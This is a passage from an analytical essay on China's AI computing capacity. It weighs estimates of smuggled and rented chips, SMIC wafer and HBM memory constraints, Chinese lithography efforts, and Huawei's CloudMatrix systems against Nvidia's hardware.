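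Official statistics are a better check. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China had 788 exaflops of 16-bit AI compute in June 2025, or about 800,000 H100e. A government speech put the total at 1,590 exaflops by the end of that year. If the speech used the same measure, that is 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China. But the official total would then have doubled in six months, so the definition may have changed.

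### Why the published figures differ

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, counting the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips they own but not smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's figures for the same categories add up to about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts the total sold worldwide by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million, which makes China's share 6%.

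Including smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese chipmakers brings the figure to about 9%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a similar figure in its newest estimate, with about 10% of AI compute since 2022 ending up in China and 72% in the United States. Including rented chips raises China's share to 14%.

Nobody knows precisely how much computing power has been smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The newer *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster who interviewed Huang.) At Musk's figure of 3 kilowatts per GB300, that would be half a million chips, or about 1.2 million H100e, though a mix of older chips would give a different total.

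Part of their evidence comes from customs records. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending to China. Some of the gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it ships it. If a Taiwanese server travels through Malaysia, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan doesn't count it as an export to China. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines.

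Renting is even harder to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the total at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, with the lower end more likely. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, October 2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, gave a figure of one million for 2026 and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The projection predates the November rule on remote access.

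Production estimates vary too, because some people count dies and others count finished chips. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacks enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each Ascend 910C also uses two dies. Huang's figure of "millions" of Huawei chips would be more plausible if he meant dies.

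The most recent comparison, from 2 December 2026, looks much better for China than Epoch AI's 25 to 1. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and forecasts that the American total will be 6 or 7 times as large in 2027. Strict enforcement against smuggling and renting, combined with an end to sales of Nvidia's H200, would raise the ratio to 12. By 2030 it could be between 3 and 17, depending on American policy and Chinese production. The Rhodium Group and Epoch AI ratios are compatible because Rhodium Group includes the American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle and rent, which give China several times as much compute as its own factories could supply.

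### Does the yardstick flatter Nvidia?

Epoch AI repeated its comparison using memory bandwidth, which H100e ratings leave out, and assumed that Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM. Switching to bandwidth raised Huawei's 2026 output from about 0.5% of Nvidia's to 1.4%, and its 2028 output from 1% to 3.2%. Applying the same conversion to all 1.5 million Huawei chips of 2026, including those with foreign or slower memory, raises Huawei's figure from 4% to between 5 and 6%, but Nvidia still ships about 18 times as much bandwidth.

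Comparing chips by their 8-bit speed also understates Nvidia's lead. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that this measure leaves out the ability of Nvidia's newest chips to calculate with 4-bit numbers, which roughly doubles their speed. On Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B300 is about five times as fast as an Ascend 950 at 8 bits and nearly seven times as fast at 4 bits. The choice of unit may partly explain why the Institute for Progress, a think tank whose estimate Feith cites in a Hudson Institute publication, puts Huawei's 2026 production at only 1 to 2% of America's.

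Besides Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller firms account for about 22% of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count. If they have the same share in 2026, total Chinese production will be about 1.1 million H100e, or 5% of Nvidia's. Google and Amazon also use large numbers of their own chips, so including every company on both sides would not narrow the gap between China and the United States much.

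### Whether China already has enough

Huang's claim that China already has enough compute is a more serious objection, because it could be true even if every estimate above is correct. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have the same rated speed as H100s. On paper, China's estimated 2.8 million H100e could repeat that run in an hour. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* says DeepSeek's success persuaded some people that a competitive lab doesn't need masses of the latest hardware. Heim's forecast that Chinese models would catch up also suggests that a large gap in compute may not lead to an equally large gap in model capability.

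McGuire conceded to ChinaTalk that China could "potentially" support one real competitor in its own market if it put all its efforts into a single firm and did nothing abroad, though he thought competing with the American industry would still be very hard. Chinese companies also compete fiercely with each other, which makes it hard to concentrate their chips in one place. Huawei's campus at Horinger has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, the largest American site. Colossus 2 has roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents, more computing power than all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects only 141,000 H100 equivalents at the campus by early 2028.

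McGuire also reports that the compute used in a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that pace, a cluster just large enough to train this year's best model would have less than a quarter of the compute needed to train next year's. A country with a seventh of its rival's compute could match the rival's largest run about 16 months later.

Labs still need chips after they have trained a good model. Corvino estimates that Chinese developers use about 298 million H100-equivalent hours a year on training and experiments, over a hundred times DeepSeek's reported training run, and that serving users takes several times more. Extra chips also let a lab test more ideas, which strengthens Dwarkesh Patel's case against Huang's threshold. More efficient methods don't remove the advantage of having more chips, since American labs can apply DeepSeek's published techniques to their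 larger stock.

That reply shows that more compute is useful, but not that ten times the compute gives ten times the advantage. A state that wants one model that can find flaws in its rivals' software may already have enough chips to train and run it. But a company that wants to sell AI to hundreds of millions of people, or run thousands of research experiments at once, can always use more.

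## What limits Chinese chip production: memory, wafers and tools

Huang claims that China can make up for weak chips by using four or ten times as many, but this works only if enough chips can be made. He is probably right that China has plenty of processor dies. But most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in Huawei's chips came from a stockpile of foreign-made memory that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026, and Chinese memory makers have only just begun to replace it.

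### Printing 7 nm chips without EUV

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer, a disc of silicon that the factory later cuts into dies. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer patterns. EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC is limited to immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193 nanometres and sharpen the image by sending the light through a film of water. They can print features of the 28 nm generation in a single exposure, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), and factories can use them to reach 7 nm by multipatterning.

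Multipatterning means splitting one dense pattern into several sparser ones and printing them one after another. A layer that takes four exposures uses the machine for about four times as long as a layer that takes one, and each exposure has to line up almost perfectly with the ones before it. So SMIC gets fewer wafers out of each machine, and each extra exposure adds a chance of spoiling the wafer.

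SMIC's transistors are also larger than TSMC's. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should raise that density by about 20%, but TSMC is also improving, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to remain about twice as dense through 2030. A Chinese designer therefore needs about twice the area of silicon to match the number of transistors in an Nvidia chip.

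More area brings more defects. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies that escape them is:

*yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)*

Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that defect rate, only 18% of dies the size of the Ascend 910C's (665 mm²) would work, against 35% of dies the size of the Ascend 950's (400 mm²). A standard 12-inch wafer has room for roughly 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones, so SMIC would get about 14 working dies per wafer at the larger size and 50 at the smaller. By making each die 40% smaller, Huawei could expect about three and a half times as many working dies per wafer. Low yield was a less pressing problem for the 910C because TSMC had made many of its dies.

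### Whether SMIC's wafers are running short

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published by SemiAnalysis in September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues argued that wafers were no longer the bottleneck. They estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and thought Ascend production would need at most 20,000. Huawei also had a "die bank" of 2.9 million dies that TSMC had made for it in breach of US controls, and they expected this stock to last until about mid-2026. Huawei was building its own factories too, and in 2024 it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment, more than all but three other companies.

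Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.07 million chips of the 950 series in 2026, with two dies each. At 50 good dies per wafer, based on the yields above, that takes about 43,000 wafers a year, or 3,600 a month, which is 6% of the advanced capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast. If the yield were a third as high, Huawei would still need less than a fifth of that capacity. Huawei's phone chips and the AI chips of Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, need some of the same capacity, but there seems to be plenty.

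Reports from November 2026, however, suggest that SMIC has little spare capacity. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, said that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). SMIC's own figure for the third quarter was 97.3%, up from 93.7% in the second, and its management expects wafers to stay scarce in 2027, according to the Everbright Securities analysts 付 and 王 (2026) in *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*.

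These percentages cover the whole company, which makes many more simple chips than advanced ones. SMIC can process the equivalent of 1.12 million 8-inch wafers a month, or about 500,000 of the 12-inch kind. If SemiAnalysis's figure of 60,000 advanced wafers is right, they are about an eighth of that capacity. The financial site 中财网's *中芯国际Q3超预期 AI配套芯片拉动成熟制程供不应求* (2026) links the full factories to demand for power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. AI servers need these chips too, but factories make them on older processes.

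The company-wide figure implies that SMIC's advanced lines would be more than three-quarters full even if all its idle capacity were at 7 nm. But SMIC could make more Ascends on a full line by making fewer phone chips. Patel and his co-authors thought Huawei could accept this, because Xiaomi and Oppo still get their phone chips from TSMC and China would still have enough phones.

Comparing the supply of dies with the number of finished chips gives better evidence. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million older 910Bs, but Huawei to finish only 805,000 chips of all kinds, including those with TSMC dies, because it would run out of memory. Beijing also seemed to see memory as the bottleneck. In trade talks that year, it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

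Half of Huawei's chips in 2026 are 950PRs, which don't use HBM, so a shortage of HBM doesn't directly explain why Huawei wouldn't make three million of them if wafers are plentiful. The most likely reason is that the 950PR is good at processing prompts but poor at generating answers. A data centre therefore also needs chips with fast memory, and extra 950PRs would be hard to use without more of those chips. But it's also possible that wafers, packaging or ordinary memory are scarcer than SemiAnalysis thought.

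### How a memory maker builds HBM

HBM starts as wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The maker etches deep vertical holes into the silicon and fills them with copper, which will carry signals and power between layers. It glues each wafer to a carrier for support and grinds the wafer down to a thickness of about 50 micrometres. It then cuts the wafer into dies and stacks eight or twelve of them, joined by tiny solder bumps.

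Losses compound with each layer. Suppose a stack of eight works only if every layer is attached properly, and each layer is equally likely to fail. A maker that succeeds with 95.6% of layers ends up with 70% good stacks, while one that succeeds with 84% ends up with 25%. With stacks of twelve, the first maker would get 58% and the second 12%.

Those results match the actual gap fairly well. Only 20 to 30% of the HBM3E (a recent generation of HBM) that CXMT makes is usable, against about 70% at SK Hynix, according to two sources in *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (Reuters, 2026). CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers, and one source expected limited production by the end of the year. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. It will still probably cost more than the foreign product, because CXMT has to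 throw away or rework most of what it makes.

A company would not normally start production with yields like these. CXMT is going ahead because Chinese AI chipmakers can't get enough memory to make more chips, the same people said. In September 2026 Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller firms raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50% as memory costs rose.

CXMT was the world's fourth-largest DRAM supplier in the second quarter of 2026, with 10% of revenue. It therefore has plenty of DRAM wafers, but it has to learn how to turn more of them into HBM stacks. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was putting 5,000 wafers a month into HBM at the end of 2025 and will put in 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI uses these estimates in its model. The 2028 figure would be a fifth of CXMT's DRAM wafers.

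### The stockpile, and why 2026 is a turning point

Huawei has made most of its AI chips with Korean memory. On 2 December 2024, the United States announced export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and required full compliance by the end of the month. Chinese buyers had expected the controls. Samsung supplied them with 11.4 million stacks of HBM, including seven million in the weeks between the announcement and enforcement. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million.

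A 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million chips. To estimate how many stacks were left by 2026, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, and that a fifth of chips fail in packaging, wasting their memory. On that basis, 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each used up 1.5 million stacks, and 610,000 910Cs used up 6.1 million. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 to that figure, because HBM smuggled in during 2025 let Huawei save part of its stockpile.

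The table below shows Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, which includes those 430,000 chips. The last column converts the chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e), using the ratings of 0.76 for a 910C and about 0.5 for a 950.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
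| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chips with foreign HBM make up a third of the total but provide over 40% of the compute. Almost all of that compute comes from the 910C, and Huawei can't make more 910Cs in 2027 unless it finds more of the old foreign HBM. Chips with Chinese HBM, smuggled HBM or slower memory will have to replace them. If none of these grows quickly enough, Huawei's output could fall while demand for its chips is still rising.

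The smuggling estimate is the least certain, and Epoch AI itself calls it highly speculative. Analysts suspect two Samsung distributors of selling HBM to China. Epoch AI treated all of the unusual growth in their revenue as smuggled HBM and converted it into memory at $15 per gigabyte.

The estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high. In Epoch AI's model, CXMT and XMC supply nearly a million stacks in time for 2026 chips, enough for 240,000 950DTs at four stacks each. But *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November, although Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. Either an unnamed supplier is further along than its rivals, or Huawei's HBM is foreign, or 240,000 is an overestimate. Excluding Chinese HBM altogether would cut Huawei's compute for 2026 by only 14%, but it would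 matter much more for 2027, when Huawei will depend on Chinese supply.

SemiAnalysis had expected the turning point to come sooner. In September 2025 it predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM, and said slower memory was unsuitable for large-scale use. Huawei got around the shortage with the 950PR, although Chinese companies can't use it as freely as a chip with HBM.

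### A gap of two hundred on Chinese memory alone

Epoch AI modelled what Huawei could make without foreign memory, assuming that HBM came only from CXMT and XMC and excluding the 950PR. Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in this model depends on how much usable HBM each has and how much compute each pairs with a gigabyte of it.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
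| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

The usable HBM in the first row already accounts for both yield and the number of wafers. The third row is the product of the first two. This gap is much larger than the 25-fold gap in the previous section, because that comparison also included Huawei's stockpile, its smuggled memory and the 950PR.

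CXMT's expansion and better yields cut the memory gap to about a seventh of its size in two years. But the speed of Nvidia's chips improves much faster than that of Huawei's, so Nvidia's lead in arithmetic per gigabyte of memory widens. By 2028 the two disadvantages are about equally large. Huawei's total output using Chinese memory would grow from about 120,000 H100e to around a million.

The ninefold advantage in 2028 depends heavily on a guess about how much HBM Nvidia will put in the Rubin Ultra, its main chip for that year. Early reports said a terabyte, but more recent ones say Nvidia is considering as little as 192 gigabytes because memory is so scarce. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. If Nvidia went back to a terabyte with the same total supply of HBM, it could make only about a quarter as many of these chips, and the gap would shrink from 100 times to roughly 25, even though China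 would have no more compute.

### The optimistic case for 2030

Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, in which Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e, is a rough calculation with assumptions that favour China. In this scenario, Chinese companies process two million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030, well above a published estimate of 1.4 million, and turn 30% of them into HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei puts all its memory into the Ascend 980, which has no published specifications. Epoch AI assumes the chip will be eight times as fast as the 950 and have 384 gigabytes of memory.

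At about four H100e per chip, the total comes to 3 to 4.5 million chips, only two to three times the 1.5 million Huawei is making in 2026. Most of the growth comes from making each chip much faster. SMIC can't provide that through denser transistors alone, so Huawei would have to put much more silicon into each package.

China may not have enough wafers to make that silicon. If SMIC still got 50 good dies per wafer and each provided as much compute as a die in today's 950, 12 million H100e would take nearly 80,000 wafers a month and 18 million would take almost 120,000. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's entire advanced capacity in 2027 would be 80,000 wafers a month. Better yields and denser processes would reduce the number of wafers needed, and SMIC and Huawei will keep adding factories. But SemiAnalysis's conclusion that wafers are plentiful applies while China is short of memory, and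 if China solves that problem, it could soon run short of wafers.

### The machines China can and cannot buy

Making more wafers or more HBM requires more machines. To process another 10,000 wafers a month, a factory needs extra capacity at every step, so a shortage of any one type of machine limits how far it can expand. Multipatterning increases the number of machines needed, since each advanced wafer spends more time in the lithography, etching and deposition machines.

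The table combines Epoch AI's 2026 list of stacking tools with SemiAnalysis's description of lithography in 2025.

| Machine | Main use | Foreign supply to China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | The finest patterns | Barred |
| Immersion DUV lithography | 7 nm processors, advanced DRAM | Some ASML models allowed, even at certain SMIC sites |
| Etching tools for vertical holes | HBM, stacked chips | Lam Research controlled, Tokyo Electron not |
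| Tools for filling the holes with metal | HBM, stacked chips | Controlled |
| Wafer grinders | HBM, stacked chips | Few restrictions |
| Dicing and hybrid-bonding tools | HBM, stacked chips | Not controlled |

The second row is the most important. According to SemiAnalysis, ASML's NXT:1980, which it is allowed to sell in China, can make 7 nm chips. China still accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). SMIC therefore lacks the best machines but still has access to the ones it mainly uses.

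Chinese companies have also used the delays between one country's controls and another's. Japan and the Netherlands have often matched new American rules six months late or not at all, which gave buyers time to rush through years' worth of orders. CXMT stockpiled tools in 2024 because it expected Washington to blacklist it, but Washington didn't do so then. CXMT can't buy the newest machines for bonding memory layers, but SemiAnalysis thinks it can run older ones more slowly without much extra cost. The forecast rise to 100,000 HBM wafers a month is therefore plausible, even though some of the necessary tools are under export controls. A stockpile of machines also lasts longer than a stockpile of memory, because a factory can use the same machine for years if it can get spare parts and repairs.

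### China's own lithography

In July 2026 news came out that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines. It aimed to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. ASML makes 130 a year (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*).

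A month earlier the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. Investors took the news as a sign that China was moving faster, and ASML's shares fell by more than 7% in a day. But five machines are not commercial scale, and according to the trade publication All About Industries, Chinese media compare them to a model that ASML introduced in 2008. The chipmakers will test them first, and nobody outside the programme knows whether they can align each exposure with the last, hour after hour, as a factory requires. If they can, and production reaches 20 machines in 2027 and keeps growing, the mid-2030s forecast will look much too late.

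SMEE, an older Shanghai toolmaker, also says it is moving its newest lithography machines into volume production and sources more than 90% of their key components in China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Neither claim shows how fine a pattern the machines print or how many wafers they process an hour. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that he remembered the excitement over an earlier Chinese DUV machine but years later had yet to hear of any factory using it for mass production.

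Chinese EUV is much further off. In October 2026 a start-up called Langdao Silex showed a prototype of the light source, one component of an EUV machine. According to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, its output was 15 watts, far below what a commercial machine needs, and it is three to five years from mass production. A complete machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and a stage that positions the wafer. The experts in Jo's article doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Epoch AI expects neither kind of advanced Chinese machine to make much difference before 2030 and assumes that SMIC will stay at the equivalent of 5 nm until then.

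### Stacking logic instead of shrinking it

Huawei is trying to overcome the limit on density with LogicFolding, a technique that splits a processor across two dies and bonds them face to face. Some signals can then travel a short distance vertically instead of crossing the chip. By 2031, Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process using 5 nm-class transistors, counting the transistors in all the layers above each square millimetre.

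Huawei is trying folding on phones first. It says that folding part of its 2026 phone processor raised density by 54%. It also reports 41% lower power use and a 13% higher top speed, but it measured these at different settings, so a phone can't have both. The first folded AI chip, the Ascend 990, is due in 2030, while Nvidia should be stacking 1.6 nm dies by 2028.

AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. An Ascend gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with around 10 for a phone processor, and stacking buries half of its circuits under the other half. Its larger dies are also more likely to be defective. On Epoch AI's figures, two phone dies would both work about half of the time, but two 800 mm² dies would both work only about 1% of the time if Huawei bonds whole wafers without knowing which dies are good. Huawei could instead test the dies first and bond only those that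 work, which would avoid much of the waste but make alignment slower and more difficult.

Huawei has access to most of the tools. Hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly, without solder, is largely outside US controls. Epoch AI reports that Chinese customers' share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last three months of the year. YMTC, a Chinese maker of storage chips, already uses hybrid bonding in its products.

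Even if LogicFolding succeeds, the limits on production would remain. A folded chip has twice the transistors because it uses twice the silicon, all of which still has to come from SMIC. LogicFolding would help Huawei get more compute from each package and each gigabyte of memory, where Nvidia's advantage is growing, but it would also use up wafers faster.

### What would have to be wrong

Forecasts of Chinese chip production have often been too low. The US government's figure for 2025 was a quarter of Epoch AI's current estimate, and SemiAnalysis underestimated the number of chips for 2026 by at least a third. Epoch AI could be making the same mistake. There are several ways Huawei could produce three to five million H100e in 2028 without its stockpile, rather than the one million in the model.

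CXMT could use more of its DRAM wafers for HBM. Epoch AI projects that it will use 20% of them in 2028, so using 40% would double the supply. CXMT would have to make less ordinary memory at a time of record sales and obtain more etching and stacking machines, but Beijing could push it to do so. Raising yields from 25% to 70% would nearly triple the HBM from each wafer, although Epoch AI already assumes some improvement by 2028.

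Huawei could also make more chips with slow memory. SemiAnalysis thought Ascend would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. If SMIC supplied that many and got 50 good dies from each, there would be enough dies for six million 950PRs a year. Even if a fifth of them failed in packaging, the rest would be worth about 2.4 million H100e. This may be the easiest way to raise the H100e total, but it is also where that measure is most misleading, because these chips would spend much of their time waiting for data unless they mainly processed prompts or new methods reduced the need for bandwidth.

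Smuggling could add more. In Epoch AI's model for 2028, smuggling in HBM equal to the whole domestic supply would add about a million H100e. That HBM would cost over $4 billion at $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI considers a very low price. Reuters' sources say HBM already costs several times the normal price through unofficial channels, so reaching four million H100e this way might cost tens of billions of dollars. Three companies make nearly all the world's HBM and sell it to a few large customers, so diverting that much unnoticed would be difficult.

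Output several times higher than Epoch AI's central estimate for 2028 is quite possible, because two or three of these together would be enough and none requires a scientific breakthrough. Output ten times higher is much less likely, because Huawei would need nearly all of them at once, as well as much of SMIC's advanced capacity.

The model could also overestimate Chinese production. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026. It treats such figures as year-end rates and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, which together cut its 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Even that cautious schedule may be too fast, because CXMT is only starting limited HBM3E production at the end of the year, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* puts mass production in 2027 at the earliest.

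## Whether abundant power can make up for weaker chips

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is a real test of Huang's claim that China can use several weak chips in place of each strong one. It links 384 Ascend 910C chips into one machine and competes with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) compared the two for SemiAnalysis in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* and found that Huawei's machine had almost twice the computing speed of Nvidia's and used about four times the power.

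### One machine against another

The totals in this table come from Liao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, an essay defending Huang's view. The last three rows divide these totals by the number of chips or by power. Speeds are for calculations with 16-bit numbers.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei as a multiple of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Petaflops | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
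| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
| Petaflops per chip | 0.78 | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| Petaflops per kilowatt | 0.54 | 1.24 | 0.43 |
| Bandwidth per kilowatt | 2.2 | 4.0 | 0.55 |

Each Ascend chip is less than a third as fast as a Blackwell chip, but Huawei's machine uses more than five times as many chips. On these figures, Nvidia's machine does 2.3 times as much arithmetic per kilowatt. Patel and colleagues put the ratio at 2.5 because they estimate a slightly higher power draw for Huawei's machine.

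The extra electricity Huawei would need to match an Nvidia rack costs little compared with the price of Nvidia's chips. Huawei would need about 230 chips and 335 kilowatts to match one rack, 190 kilowatts more than the rack uses. Power can cost five cents per kWh in western China, and at that price the extra electricity would cost about $83,000 a year. The rack's 72 Nvidia chips would cost about $2.9 million at $40,000 each, Epoch AI's rough price for the newer B300.

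The extra chips are much harder to get than the extra power. Both companies' chips have eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) each, so the 230 Ascends needed to match Nvidia's rack use 1,840 stacks, compared with 576 for the rack. Huawei's stacks are smaller, but it still uses far more memory for the same amount of computation, and memory limits its production.

By September 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has 384 chips, a thousand of them draw about 560 megawatts, or 0.05% of China's average generation. China could easily power a thousand more, but Huawei would need another 384,000 chips to build them.

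Patel and colleagues drew the same conclusion in a heading, "China has No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints." Dylan Patel told ChinaTalk that the extra power was "acceptable because China can build power infrastructure" (*Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*). Abundant power lets Huawei sell a machine that would make little sense where power is short. An operator with only 145 kilowatts would get 78 petaflops from Huawei's hardware and 180 from Nvidia's. But the comparison assumes the 384 chips are available, and Huang needs to show that China can get them.

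### Why extra chips bring less and less

Training a large model on many chips means splitting the work. Each chip calculates its share of a step, the chips exchange results, and then the next step begins. In simplified form:

*time per step = total arithmetic ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip) + time spent exchanging results*

Suppose 10,000 fast chips spend nine seconds of each step on arithmetic and one second exchanging data. Replacing them with 40,000 chips that are a quarter as fast leaves the arithmetic at nine seconds. If the exchange now takes three seconds, because the data passes through more switches, the step takes 12 seconds instead of 10. More electricity would not shorten the exchange, so getting back to 10 seconds would mean shortening the arithmetic, which would take about 51,000 of the slower chips. Engineers can hide part of the delay by sending data while the chips are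 still calculating, so the real loss may be smaller.

Large clusters also break down more often. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips, the run stopped 419 times in 54 days (陶, 2026, *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*). If breakdowns rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 64,000 would stop about every 46 minutes. Huawei's design adds parts that can fail. A CloudMatrix needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back, while Nvidia connects the chips in its rack with copper. Nvidia announced a 256-chip system with optical links in 2022 but never put it into production, because the optics made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

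Huawei tries to limit the communication problem by putting more chips in each scale-up domain, the group of chips joined by the fastest links. All 384 chips in a CloudMatrix can send data at once at their full speed of 400 gigabytes per second each. Huawei can't maintain this in its next machine, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which connects up to 8,192 chips in layers. According to Epoch AI, each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches connects eight of these groups.

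Huawei advertises two terabytes per second of bandwidth for each chip, or about one in each direction. This is the speed of the chip's own connection to the network, and data for a distant chip may then have to wait for shared links. Software therefore has to assign work that exchanges a lot of data to chips that are close together. Huawei hasn't published the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other half, which would show how serious the congestion is.

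The Atlas 950 that Huawei showed in Shanghai in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the maximum. By September, Huawei said Ascend 950 systems were in commercial use. Liao gives the planned speed of a full-size Atlas 950 as 8 exaflops on 8-bit numbers, or about 4,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, enough for 39 full-size systems.

Huawei also tries to save power. Its system design for its next chip, the Ascend 960, connects 4,096 of them and replaces 40,000 optical modules with 5,500 new units. TechNode reports that this saves more than 550 kilowatts, about as much as a whole CloudMatrix uses.

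### Chips or whole systems

ChinaTalk replied to Huang with a thought experiment about two countries, Nvidiana and Huaweiopolis, each with computing power equal to two million Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidiana has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest in a few tightly connected data centres. Huaweiopolis has about seven million, including only 50,000 frontier chips, which are scattered over several sites. ChinaTalk concludes that only Nvidiana can train the next generation of models, however many chips Huaweiopolis adds.

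ChinaTalk's reasons are that older chips can't calculate with 4-bit numbers, have slower memory, and must exchange data over a network more often because each can do less by itself. The third is the most relevant to Huang, who was counting on Huawei's skill at networking. A better network helps chips share work, but it can't deliver data to a processor as fast as the memory beside it. Eight Nvidia B200s, for example, can read 64 terabytes per second from their own memory but exchange only 14.4 terabytes per second with each other.

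Liao accepts these technical points but thinks ChinaTalk is comparing the wrong things. Huaweiopolis is a mix of old chips on ordinary networks, whereas Huawei designs its chips, links, memory and software as one machine. He argues that a system half as efficient as Nvidia's can succeed in China if customers can't rely on getting Nvidia's, because they will use the weaker system and their engineers will improve it.

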